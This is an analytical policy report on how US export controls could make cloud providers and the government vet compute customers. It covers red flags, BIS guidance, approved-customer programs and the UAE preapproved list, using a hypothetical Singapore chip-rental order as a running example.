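Industry groups disagreed on how much judgment they wanted providers to exercise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a "risk-based, privacy-conscious approach," which would let companies concentrate on the cases that worry them. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that a provider should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models when deciding whether to report anything. A risk-based duty gives the provider discretion and makes it responsible for its mistakes, while relying on certifications would remove much of both. A certification lets the government prosecute a customer for lying, but it will not expose a front company that is willing to lie.

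A bright-line rule is a fixed test that leaves no room for judgment. Customers can predict the result, auditors can check it, and a small provider can apply it without hiring former intelligence analysts. The usual complaint is that customers stop just short of the line, as with an order of 757 chips under the November 2026 rule.

The harm from customers working around a fixed rule depends on what the rule measures. A customer that stays below a compute threshold gets only as much compute as the government has decided to tolerate, unless it splits its orders. A customer that gets around an ownership rule by listing a friend as the shareholder can rent as much as it likes. Fixed rules therefore work better for quantities than for ownership. Egan and Heim's design roughly fits this pattern, since it uses a numerical threshold to decide whom to check and a mixture of lists and judgment to decide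 whom to report.

Under licensing, the government decides whether to approve a particular customer before the customer gets access. The agency can use intelligence that it could never share with the provider. It can also treat similar customers alike across the market and attach conditions to approval, and it loses no revenue by refusing a customer. The case for licensing is strong where a wrong approval would be hard to undo.

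But under the November 2026 rule, licensing begins only after a private company has concluded that a restricted-country company is involved. If a front company is well disguised, nobody applies for a license and BIS never reviews the order. To close that gap, the government would have to require a license for every large order, or for every large order from a customer whose ownership the provider cannot establish. The second option would take much less work and would send officials the cases where their information is most useful.

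### Objections to assessment by providers

The comments on the 2024 proposal raised four main worries about giving providers this job.

**Privacy.** CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, generally supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American infrastructure but objected to the proposal's provisions on reporting subscriber information. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argued that identity checks by "any and all" IaaS providers would threaten online speech (*Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*, 2024).

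Heim and colleagues would reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies and mostly uses data that providers already hold. Providers could keep the records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This answers much of the objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. Part of the objection remains because Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and identity numbers of individuals, some of them in countries with strict privacy laws.

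**Discrimination by nationality.** The Commerce Department (2024) proposed identity checks for "foreign persons," and Egan and Heim's profiles could cover more of a person's background. A provider might report a Singaporean company because its chief scientist also holds a post at a Chinese university. Providers that fear penalties might go beyond the profiles and avoid customers with Chinese names altogether.

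The best reply is to base the test on facts about the company, such as where its parent has its headquarters, and to have the government write the criteria so that sales staff do not improvise their own. Heim and colleagues would also extend the checks to American developers of the most advanced models, which would remove the distinction between foreign and domestic customers at that level. By contrast, according to Friedman (2024), in *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, the software trade group BSA wanted the rule to focus more narrowly on foreign ownership. That would reduce costs but make nationality matter more.

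Neither reply solves the problem for export control rules, which are meant to treat companies from some countries differently. Customers would have at least some protection against a provider's prejudice or carelessness if they could learn why the provider refused them and contest the decision.

Governments already give private companies some police work. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some cases deny them boarding, and to laws that make cloud companies report child sexual abuse material they detect. These duties mostly concern things a company can observe, whereas deciding whether a fund's investors have "significant ties" to China is closer to an investigation.

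In a joint letter summarized by SIIA (2024), several trade associations recommended that providers run programs to deter abuse rather than identify customers. CCIA warned that the proposal's costs would hamper the work providers already do against abuse. Monitoring for misuse is a serious option against hacking, the original concern, because an attack launched from a rented server leaves traces and a hacker can pass an identity check with a stolen identity. Monitoring does far less to enforce chip controls, because a training run looks the same whether the customer's parent company is in Singapore or Shanghai.

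The Chamber of Commerce called KYC requirements costly and especially burdensome for small businesses. Slack and colleagues pointed to internal and outside audits, government approval of identification programs, and notices about red flags. They also noted that the proposal defined IaaS broadly enough to include services such as domain name resolution, which turns web addresses into numerical ones.

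Heim and Egan had a good answer to the cost objection for their own scheme. Banks' compliance costs are high, but financial KYC applies to every customer, while Heim and Egan's scheme would apply only to the largest AI developers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $350 million on rented H100s at 2023 prices, and fewer than a dozen developers worked at anything like that scale. A provider serving them could afford compliance staff.

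That answer does not apply to the November 2026 rule. The Singapore order costs about a fortieth as much as that training run, and many more companies can place orders of that size with many more providers. Heim and colleagues accept that new duties could raise barriers to entry and give the largest cloud companies even more of the market. They suggest that standards bodies could help by providing accessible tools. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, was studying a consortium through which providers might qualify for an exemption from customer identification.

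### Objections to assessment by the government

If officials assess every large customer, they will hold files even on those who have done nothing suspicious. Foreign companies have some reason to object. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that American cloud reporting threatened trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance.

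Reporting only suspicious customers would reduce the surveillance, but the agency would again depend on providers' judgment. Another option is to change which government gets the information. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is located, perhaps on condition that this government share some information with the United States. Allison and Triolo would have AI developers report to their own governments, while cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had done so. Both ideas would probably make the scheme more acceptable in Paris. They work less well for the Singapore order, because Singapore's government may know little about a fund registered elsewhere and does not enforce American export rules.

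Government review could also delay orders, since one agency would have to handle them from every provider and some customers need chips within a week. Egan and Heim's scheme would mostly avoid this because its threshold is high enough that a small team could know every customer. With a threshold of around 750 chips, the agency would need to sort cases, for example by clearing simple ones automatically and reviewing only those with unexplained ownership. Treating orders as approved after a deadline would protect customers, but it would also reward anyone who could keep the agency confused until then.

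### The Singapore order under each design

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the Singapore company would not have been examined if the government had set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, because its order would fall far short even of the first warning, at 50% of that threshold. The comparison of the two designs therefore assumes that checks begin at 12,000,000 TPP, the figure in the November 2026 rule.

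If the provider assesses the risk, the Malaysian operator gets the company's papers through the reseller. The company is not on the sanctions list or the Entity List, and its founders live in Singapore. The undisclosed fund matches the factor for unclear sources of money, so the operator reports it to Commerce and asks who the investors are. The fund's manager certifies in a signed letter that no company from a restricted country controls it, which the operator cannot test. If the operator refuses the customer, it loses about $8.6 million, and if it accepts, it can point to the letter later. It will probably accept, so the chips will be running while Commerce reads the report.

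If the government assesses the risk, the operator sends the same papers to the agency and waits. The agency may find that the fund has invested in other companies that rent chips, or that an intelligence report links the fund to Shanghai. It can refuse the order without telling the operator what it knows. It may instead recognize the fund as a harmless family investment vehicle and approve an order that a cautious provider would have turned away.

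If the agency has never heard of the fund, it has little more information than the operator did. But the agency can insist on the investors' names without losing any revenue. Keeping the chips idle during a six-week review would cost the operator $96,000 a day at the 2023 price, or about $4 million in total. The operator is more likely to rent them to someone else, and the Singapore company would then lose its place even if the agency cleared it.

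## How should government tell providers what to look for?

A provider that checks its own customers needs to know what the government considers suspicious, even if officials make the final decision about the customers it refers to them. BIS passes on this information in several ways, from a public list of warning signs to a letter sent to a single company about one customer.

### Public lists and private letters

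The most general tool is the list of red flags in the export regulations, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which had 29 entries by January 2026. Many of the entries could apply to almost any product, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated lasers or a customer offers cash for something that buyers normally finance.

A typology describes a known pattern of abuse, so companies can see how separate signs fit together. In a 2023 analysis, for example, FinCEN used banks' reports to describe which American goods were reaching Russia and which countries and intermediaries were helping to move them.

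Lists of named parties, the best known of which is BIS's Entity List, leave less to interpretation. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to BIS, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, which makes it harder to correct a mistaken listing than to make one.

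BIS also contacts companies privately. BIS (2024) explained what it expects of those that hear from it:

| Instrument | Who receives it | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General red flags | Everyone | Inquire if a transaction matches one |
| Entity List and other public lists | Everyone | Get a license or follow whatever other restriction the listing carries |
| Supplier-list letter | Selected companies, even if they have never dealt with the named parties | Look closely at any deal with those parties and resolve any red flags |
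| Project Guardian request | A company that may hear from a particular buyer or be asked for a particular item | Refuse or suspend the order and call a BIS field office |
| Red-flag letter | A company whose customer may have illegally passed on its products | Resolve the red flag before filling another order |
| "Is informed" letter | A company that BIS wants to stop from making certain sales without approval | Apply for a license, because going ahead without one is a violation |

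Companies have reasons to take even the informal notices seriously. If a company goes ahead despite an unresolved red flag that BIS raised with it, BIS treats this as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty. Helping with a Project Guardian request counts in a company's favor, even in a later, unrelated case.

### What a red flag does in law

An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says about who will use a product and for what, unless there is a red flag. If the exporter has information that raises one, it must ask questions and decide whether the answers explain the problem. It can go ahead if they do, and otherwise should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application.

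BIS notes that this guidance does not change the regulations. It has legal force because being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. A company that sells despite an unexplained red flag therefore risks a finding that it knew about the violation. What an employee knows can also count against the firm. If a salesperson at the Malaysian operator hears that the Singapore company is training a model for a client in Shenzhen, the operator may not be able to plead ignorance, even if its compliance staff never heard about it.

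BIS's advice describes the warning sign, but the company has to notice it, investigate it and judge the explanation. BIS may never see the case unless the company applies for a license, and the company faces the penalty if it judges wrongly.

The line between a warning sign and knowledge can be thin. In BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), the agency told banks that some red flags may be enough on their own to establish knowledge. It named four:

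- a customer's refusal to give details, including details of its ownership
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list
- an address shared with a listed party, or one that BIS considers high-risk
- a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern

BIS did not generally expect banks to screen every payment as it happened, but a red flag that a bank finds afterward can give it knowledge in later dealings with the same customer. If BIS applied the same reasoning to rented compute, an operator that found a red flag in the second month of a contract would have to address it before continuing into the third.

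BIS can also create knowledge by publishing its own conclusions. In May 2025 it warned that certain Chinese-designed chips, including some Huawei Ascend models, had likely been developed in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the warning as giving industry BIS's own knowledge, since a company that deals in those chips can hardly claim it was unaware. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets the documents BIS issued that month as preparation for more cases based on high probability.

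Under this system, a cloud company can avoid knowing who owns its customers by never asking. BIS forbids companies to "self-blind," meaning to cut off information that would reach them in the normal course of business, but that ban doesn't cover information a company never collected. BIS began to address this in 2025 by treating some missing answers as red flags in themselves, and the November 2026 rule presumes knowledge when a data center doesn't answer.

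### The May 2025 guidance

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, seven due diligence steps and the information that sellers should collect. BIS wrote it mainly for companies that sell chips and servers, so the "customer" is usually whoever buys the hardware, such as a data center operator.

Two of the red flags concern buying history. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and the other is that its purchases rose significantly afterward. Several concern addresses, such as a home address for an order too large for personal use, a virtual office, or premises shared with a company on a restricted-party list. A seller should also be wary if the customer has little or no online presence, or if the seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent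 is headquartered.

The remaining signs are that the data center cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, or that the buyer is an IaaS provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that guidance BIS issued at the time specifically mentioned non-US IaaS providers, while earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only US ones.

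Due diligence starts with checking when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. Sellers should also tell customers about the license rules and get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. The data center should confirm in writing that the end user is allowed to operate there and that its infrastructure can support the servers. BIS considers it good practice for the seller to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Data centers that can run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts deserve extra scrutiny, because they could supply a lot of compute to companies from restricted countries.

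BIS also wants IaaS providers to attest that they are not giving restricted-country companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. Under the narrower legal warning that accompanied this, a license might be necessary if an operator knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help develop weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered any "U.S. person" who supports such training, which would seem to include an American provider running chips in Virginia. But a provider will rarely learn that a customer's model has a military purpose. For foreign data centers, the November 2026 rule dropped the purpose test above its compute threshold.

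### The Singapore order under the guidance

The chip supplier would check the Malaysian operator first. If the operator opened in 2024, it would match the red flag for companies that had no advanced chips before October 2022. The operator could probably answer the infrastructure question easily. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 800 chips need about one megawatt before cooling.

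The supplier would then ask whether any of the operator's users are headquartered in China. The operator could truthfully say that the Singapore company is not, even though a parent in Shanghai owns the fund that controls it. The red flag about ultimate parents would not help, because read literally it concerns the supplier's own customer, the operator. The May 2025 red flags therefore miss the Shanghai parent, the one suspicious fact in the case. The attestation about training on behalf of restricted-country companies could still catch a model built for that parent, if somebody asked the Singapore company whom the model was for.

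The operator would do better to apply the red flags to its own customers, even though BIS did not write them for that purpose. The opaque fund would stand out immediately because nobody could say where the company's ultimate parent was based. The company would probably also match the red flag for buyers that had no advanced chips before October 2022, but so would most young AI companies.

### Does guidance help companies detect evasion?

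The best evidence comes from the alerts that banks received during the war in Ukraine. In June 2022, BIS and FinCEN issued a joint alert on how Russia might evade export controls. It contained nearly two dozen red flags and a list of goods that Russia's military might want, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report*. The agencies asked banks to put a key term in any suspicious activity report the alert prompted, so that investigators could find those reports. They issued a second alert in May 2023.

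FinCEN later found 333 reports that mentioned the alerts, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. The agencies used the reports as leads for BIS investigators and as support for additions to the Entity List, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice Emphasizing That Financial Institutions Should Monitor*. In November 2023 they extended the approach to evasion worldwide, with 13 red flags and a new key term.

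These figures show that banks responded and that investigators found some of the reports useful. But they come from the agencies that wrote the alerts, and they don't show how many of the reports banks would have filed anyway, how many were wrong, or how much evasion banks missed.

BIS later gave companies more specific information. In 2024 it began sending red-flag letters to companies whose products had turned up in Russian missiles, drones and other military equipment. The letters included a list of 700 foreign suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). BIS also recommended that companies screen buyers against the website of the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative that uses public trade data to identify companies shipping sensitive goods to Russia. In its 2025 foundry rule, BIS similarly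 moved from general guidance to naming companies.

Guidance is more useful if companies learn whether they are applying it well. In its 2024 guidance to banks, BIS said that after a bank files a report, the agency may send it information establishing that a violation has occurred or is about to. The bank must then avoid financing the trade, if necessary by dropping the customer. But BIS did not say it would tell a bank when its suspicion was unfounded. Banks may therefore learn that some reports were right but not which were false alarms, so they have little basis for narrowing their search. A compute provider would face the same problem, and it probably has fewer past cases to learn from.

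### Three objections to red flags

It is fair to call some of the red flags vague. One of the May 2025 entries refers to differences between the English and non-English versions of a company's website "that raise red flags," which is circular. The two entries on buying history are fairly clear but too broad. Together they cover every customer that had no advanced chips before October 2022 and every earlier customer whose purchases have since grown significantly. Few companies in the AI industry fall outside both groups. Sellers that inquired thoroughly into every match would spend much of their time on ordinary buyers.

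BIS could rank the red flags, as it did when it told banks which four might be enough on their own. For compute, a customer's refusal to identify its ultimate parent should rank near the top, and a recent incorporation date should probably count only alongside something else. BIS could also give real examples in confidential briefings. It wrote the May 2025 red flags in response to diversion schemes it had already identified, but the guidance does not describe any of them. An operator would learn more from a short account of how one Chinese company rented chips through a reseller than from another red flag.

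Red flags also go out of date quickly. BIS did not amend the list in the export regulations from 1997 to 2013, but it did so four times between October 2023 and September 2025. The only entry written for IaaS providers, added in January 2025, told them to inquire when they helped train certain advanced models for customers outside a favored group of countries, because exporting the finished model might require a license. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind this entry, yet the entry was still on the list in January 2026. The November 2026 rule then abolished the license requirement for such models, as Holland & Knight notes.

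Another entry, from September 2025, concerned foreign companies with owners on the Entity List. An exporter that knew of such an owner had to determine the owner's percentage stake or, if it could not, get any license the listing required. About six weeks later, BIS suspended the entry until November 9, 2026. Announcements can also confuse companies about older duties. In 2026 BIS had to confirm that the license requirement for companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in restricted countries still applied despite its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

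Numerical criteria can also become outdated. The Singapore company's order exceeds the November 2026 threshold but uses only about one megawatt, so a data center could supply a restricted amount of compute while staying far below the 10 megawatts that BIS singled out in 2025. Regular revisions would help, particularly if BIS reviewed every red flag whenever it changed the rule behind it. Too many revisions, though, would burden small operators with new forms and training.

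The last objection is that a published list tells evaders what to avoid. They can buy an old company to get an early incorporation date, rent an office and build a website, all for very little compared with the price of a large chip order. Other signs remain useful after publication because they are expensive to fake. For example, a site visit can show whether a data center has enough power to run the servers. BIS can therefore publish these signs and share the rest privately, although a confidential list sent to hundreds of companies will probably leak.

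The names of suspects are the most sensitive information. BIS could distribute its Russia list fairly freely because it came from commercially available data, but government could not share a name from an informant or an intercepted message as freely.

Suppose BIS has intelligence linking the Singapore company's fund to Shanghai. If it puts the fund on the Entity List, every supplier and operator will see the name, but the fund's managers will see it too and can set up another fund. If it sends the Malaysian operator a Project Guardian request, the operator will probably suspend the order and call BIS. The managers may learn nothing, but the Singapore company may never find out why it lost the order or get a chance to explain.

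An "is informed" letter requiring a license would be fairer and more reliable. BIS would make the decision itself, using evidence that the operator cannot see, and the operator could apply for a license. The November 2026 rule lets BIS send such a letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will go to a restricted data center use. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, so the reseller could take the same order to another operator. To prevent that, BIS would have to write to every operator with 800 chips to rent, and by then the fund would probably have heard about it.

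## Could government keep a list of approved compute customers?

Any warning about the Singapore company's fund loses its value once the managers set up a new fund. Screening customers against the Entity List has the same weakness, because an operator will find nothing on a company BIS has never heard of. An approved-customer list avoids this by treating every customer as unapproved until the government adds it, so a front company set up last week gains nothing from being unknown.

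*Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to add a company to BIS's list of trusted foreign companies, called validated end users, but only a majority vote to remove one. The Entity List's rules are the opposite, so under either system a company that officials disagree about will usually get the stricter treatment.

Most approval programs follow the same steps. A company applies and describes its owners, business and controls. Officials check the application against their criteria and sometimes visit the company. Approved companies get lighter treatment, such as fewer inspections or no need for individual licenses. The company then reports changes and is reviewed again every few years, and officials can suspend or remove it between reviews.

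The effect on unlisted companies depends on whether listing is optional or required. Validated status is optional. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general rules for the program, a company that fails to get it faces no new license requirement and can still receive ordinary licenses. If listing is required, unlisted companies need special permission to do business at all, so a slow or mistaken decision harms them much more.

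### Trusted traders and known shippers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US customs officials needed to inspect cargo more closely without stopping trade. They created the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary program for importers, carriers and other companies that move goods. An applicant describes its security, including how it checks employees and suppliers. Customs reviews the description and later sends specialists to check it. Customs inspects members' cargo less often, and moves it to the front of the line when selecting it for inspection.

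A 2006 law, the SAFE Port Act, gave CTPAT members more benefits as they proved more about their security. It also called for a visit to each member within a year of joining, where practicable, and another at least every four years. By the mid-2010s CTPAT had more than 11,000 members. Visiting each one every four years would mean about 2,750 visits a year, or 11 every working day.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2005 that customs was reducing inspections for importers before checking their claims, and had visited only about one in ten members. In 2017 it found that customs could not reliably show whether members were getting the promised benefits, because its data were poor. A compute list could easily have both problems. If BIS granted benefits based on applications alone, it would reward good paperwork, but if every company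 had to wait for a visit, few would apply.

Other countries have similar programs for authorized economic operators, a term the World Customs Organization adopted in 2005. The European Union also checks whether a company is solvent, keeps adequate records and has complied with customs and tax law. Governments can recognize one another's members, as the United States does with the European Union and Singapore. Mutual recognition could suit compute, since Singapore's government can examine a Singaporean company more easily than BIS can. But a government that recognizes another's members also accepts the other's mistakes in approving them. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that EU countries applied the rules unevenly, even though approval in one country counts in all of them.

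The Transportation Security Administration's known-shipper program admitted far more companies and checked them much less. Passenger planes could carry cargo only from shippers that the airline or freight forwarder had established as legitimate. In 2005 GAO reported that the agency's central database held about 400,000 shippers, less than a third of the estimated total, and questioned how reliable the information was.

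In 2007, Congress required screening of all cargo on passenger planes within three years and specified that looking up a shipper in the database did not count as screening by itself. A legitimate company can ship a bomb without knowing it. An approved compute customer can likewise lose control of its account, so a list cannot replace monitoring of how the chips are used.

### Chip factories in China

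BIS created the validated end-user program in 2007 for companies in China, and later extended it to India. Exporters can ship specified items to an approved facility without applying for a license each time. The facility must certify how it will use the items and allow officials to review its records and premises. An exporter can also apply for approval on a customer's behalf, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. A similar rule for compute would let the Malaysian operator sponsor the Singapore company.

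GAO reported in 2008 that the United States and China had not reached an agreement on visits to validated end users, so BIS might be unable to confirm that sensitive equipment was being used as promised. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was one of the first five companies BIS approved. In December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List over its links to the Chinese military.

The program's most valuable members in recent years were foreign chipmakers with factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, used validated status to bring in American chipmaking tools without individual licenses. In 2025 BIS announced that it would end their status on December 31. Taiwan's TSMC lost the same status for its factory in Nanjing. The Biden administration had only expanded the program, which is much older, though McPherson (2025) called it "Biden-era" in *BIS Ending Validated End User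 (VEU) Program*.

BIS objected to an arrangement that gave foreign companies in China easier access than their American competitors, but it did not accuse the chipmakers of diverting anything. It said it would license what the existing factories needed but not expansion or upgrades, and it expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year. The companies later received annual licenses for 2026, so they kept operating but had to reapply each year.

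A member can therefore lose its status because policy changed, even if it kept every promise. A customer whose business depends on approval would want notice and a fallback. The chipmakers had about four months' notice and a license route, and a compute list should probably offer at least that much.

### The data center program

In October 2024 BIS extended validated status to data centers in countries that needed a license for advanced chips, except US arms-embargoed countries. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an approved data center could receive chips and other necessary equipment without individual licenses. The application was demanding. A data center had to give BIS, among other things:

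- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this
- an account of its dealings with organizations on US restricted-party lists
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access
- an estimate of how much compute each use would require
- for cloud providers, the way it identified tenants and controlled what they could reach

Officials would also ask whether the host country had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. Applicants had to agree to visits by US officials, and their governments had to be involved before approval, which addressed the problem GAO had found in China. A company's application could therefore be rejected because of its government.

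Approval would come as a letter with conditions suited to the risk. For example, BIS might forbid the data center to provide compute above a certain level to companies of concern. The data center would report every six months on its inventory, compute use and current customers.

The first version lasted only a few months. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule divided data center approval into Universal and National versions, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) announced the codes exporters would use for them. According to McPherson, Universal members had to keep a majority of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, while National members could operate in specified places. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* would have required applicants to show a record of security and legal compliance, or a credible plan for it, and its criteria also covered human rights.

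In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. The approval criteria stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed them. The older program for factories remains, as National Law Review notes.

No data center appears to have won approval under any version, so the program is poor evidence about whether approval works. It seems to have stayed empty because the application was long and depended on the cooperation of the applicant's government, and because the rules changed after three months. After May 2025, companies also had little reason to spend money qualifying for a program that BIS planned to replace.

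With the removal, BIS lost the customer list it would have received twice a year, and nothing in the November 2026 rule replaces it. This loss has little to do with speeding up exports, and BIS could have kept the reporting requirement by attaching it to ordinary licenses.

### Approved and authorized chip designers

BIS's foundry rule shows how a list that speeds up access can become a requirement for access. Chip designers on BIS's list count as "approved," while those that qualify mainly because of where they are headquartered count as "authorized."

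Approved status requires an application and a decision by the same committee that handles validated end users. Authorized designers originally had until April 2026 to apply, but four days before that deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule postponing it by more than eight months. A temporary status tends to last if the industry depends on it and the permanent one takes longer than expected.

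Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packaging companies now need a license to supply certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. BIS also narrowed the route through trusted packaging companies for designers with a location or ultimate parent in several groups of countries, including the five with the new destination controls, so foundries must check each designer's location and parent separately.

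Country-based status saves BIS from examining hundreds of firms, but it depends on diplomacy as well as risk. The United Arab Emirates joined one of the favored country groups in July 2026, so a designer in Abu Dhabi can apparently qualify as authorized, unlike one in Israel.

### The list for the United Arab Emirates

The list of "preapproved entities" that Holland & Knight describes in the November 2026 rule dates from July 2026, when BIS created it following a US-Emirati agreement on AI in May 2025. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that listed recipients can receive advanced chips without a license. The November rule kept this arrangement. Most other chip shipments to the UAE need a license but have a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

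BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* contains the list. It covers Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors. It also names the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, along with eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Others can apply.

The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decides within 30 days. BIS must then notify the applicant within another five days. This is quicker than a process in which several departments must all agree. It also places the decision with officials closer to the president and gives the Defense and Energy departments no formal vote.

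The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become American companies by then, or to apply to stay on the list. Members of Congress had raised concerns about G42's ties to Chinese companies, and G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments. An expiry date makes a company prove that such a change has lasted, so BIS doesn't have to make a case for removing it.

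The list covers companies that receive hardware, not their cloud customers. A shipment qualifies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list, and it is unclear whether someone who rents the chips remotely is an end user. If renters count, G42 could hardly run a public cloud under the exemption, so by "end users" BIS probably means the companies that operate the chips. The list also does not override the data center control, so if G42 rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company from Shanghai, that use would still require a license.

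BIS calculated that the July changes would eliminate about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Its estimates suggest that using a license exception takes 1.5 hours of paperwork on average, compared with about half an hour for a license application. Companies want to be on the list because they can order chips without waiting to find out whether the government will approve.

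### How well would this work for renters of compute?

None of these programs approved a cloud company's customers. The data center program came closest, but it would have approved the cloud company itself and required it to name its customers.

| Program | Who admits members | Members | Checks after admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shippers | Airlines and freight forwarders, using a government database | About 400,000 in the database in 2005 | Screening of the cargo itself, for all cargo on passenger planes since 2010 |
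| CTPAT | Customs officials | More than 11,000 | A visit at least every four years |
| Validated factories in China and India | A committee of several departments, unanimously | A small number of companies | Records and on-site reviews, if the host country cooperates |
| Validated data centers, 2024 to 2026 | The same committee, after considering the host government's assurances | Apparently none | Customer lists and usage reports every six months, plus on-site reviews |
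| Emirati list | Commerce Secretary, consulting two other officials | Ten named companies, plus government agencies | Expiry date for two companies |

The programs that examine companies closely have few members, and those with many members rely on brief checks or on inspecting the goods. A compute list with a threshold of around 750 chips would face the same trade-off, so BIS would need either far more staff or a shorter examination.

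The 2024 application also asked mostly about buildings, networks and guards, which a company renting chips does not have. An application for renters could be much shorter, but the remaining questions, about ownership and purpose, have answers that are harder to inspect than physical security. Small companies may not have lawyers to answer them. Letting providers sponsor customers would help, although providers would naturally sponsor those that bring them the most revenue.

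AI companies can also grow too quickly for an approval process to keep up. The Singapore company might want 800 chips in January and 8,000 by December. BIS could approve it up to a fixed amount, as it could have limited data centers through conditions in their approval letters. But a successful company with a low limit would have to return to BIS every few months, while a high limit would let anyone who bought the company inherit a large allowance.

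Changes of ownership are the most serious difficulty, because a company approved as Singaporean in January can have a parent in Shanghai by June. A new investor can also gain control without buying a majority, for example through the right to appoint directors. BIS could require listed companies to report such changes in advance, but a company trying to deceive BIS would not report them. Company registries might reveal some changes, depending on what they record. Short approvals that expire automatically would limit the damage, and annual renewal seems reasonable for a company with opaque investors.

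An approved company is also a better target for criminals if operators ask it fewer questions. A thief could use its account, or an employee with access could rent chips for someone else. The 2024 rule barred data centers from passing equipment to others in the same country, even if the recipients were also approved. A customer list could similarly cover only the company's own use and forbid subletting. The operator would still have to watch for use that did not match the application.

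The Emirati list shows how easily approval can look like favoritism. The eight American companies are plausible candidates, but BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose them and not others, such as CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out AI chips. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with stakes in OpenAI and X.AI. There may be good security reasons for these decisions, but BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, so competitors had no chance to question them.

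Published criteria would reduce the suspicion, as would written reasons for refusals when officials can give them without revealing intelligence. BIS could also publish how many applications it receives and how long it takes to decide them. Unanimous voting makes it harder for one department to admit a company it favors, but it also lets one department block that company's competitors or delay every applicant.

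A deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt decision. Under the Emirati rule, the Commerce Secretary "shall" decide within 30 days, but the rule doesn't specify what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. If the list only gives companies a faster route to compute, the best default is probably that the applicant stays off the list and uses the ordinary route. If companies must be on the list to buy compute, this default would keep an honest company out of the market for as long as officials delayed. A fairer default would be provisional approval for a small amount of compute, with an end date that BIS is prepared to enforce.

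### What the Singapore company would have to show

A renter's application could be fairly short. Most of the answers could go out of date, so BIS would need to know which changes should trigger another review.

| What the company would have to show | Evidence | What should reopen the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls it | Shareholder register, the names of the fund's investors, and any agreement that lets one of them appoint directors or block decisions | A sale of shares, a new investor in the fund or a change of directors |
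| Whom it works for | Main client contracts, and an undertaking not to train or supply models for restricted-country companies without permission | A new client or partner in a restricted country |
| Why it needs 800 chips | Its product, staff, accounts and source of payment | An order above the approved amount |
| Who can use the account | A list of users, secure logins and a ban on subletting | A stolen password, or use that does not fit the stated purpose |
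| That officials can check | Consent to reviews of records and to visits, with Singapore's agreement | A refused visit or missing records |

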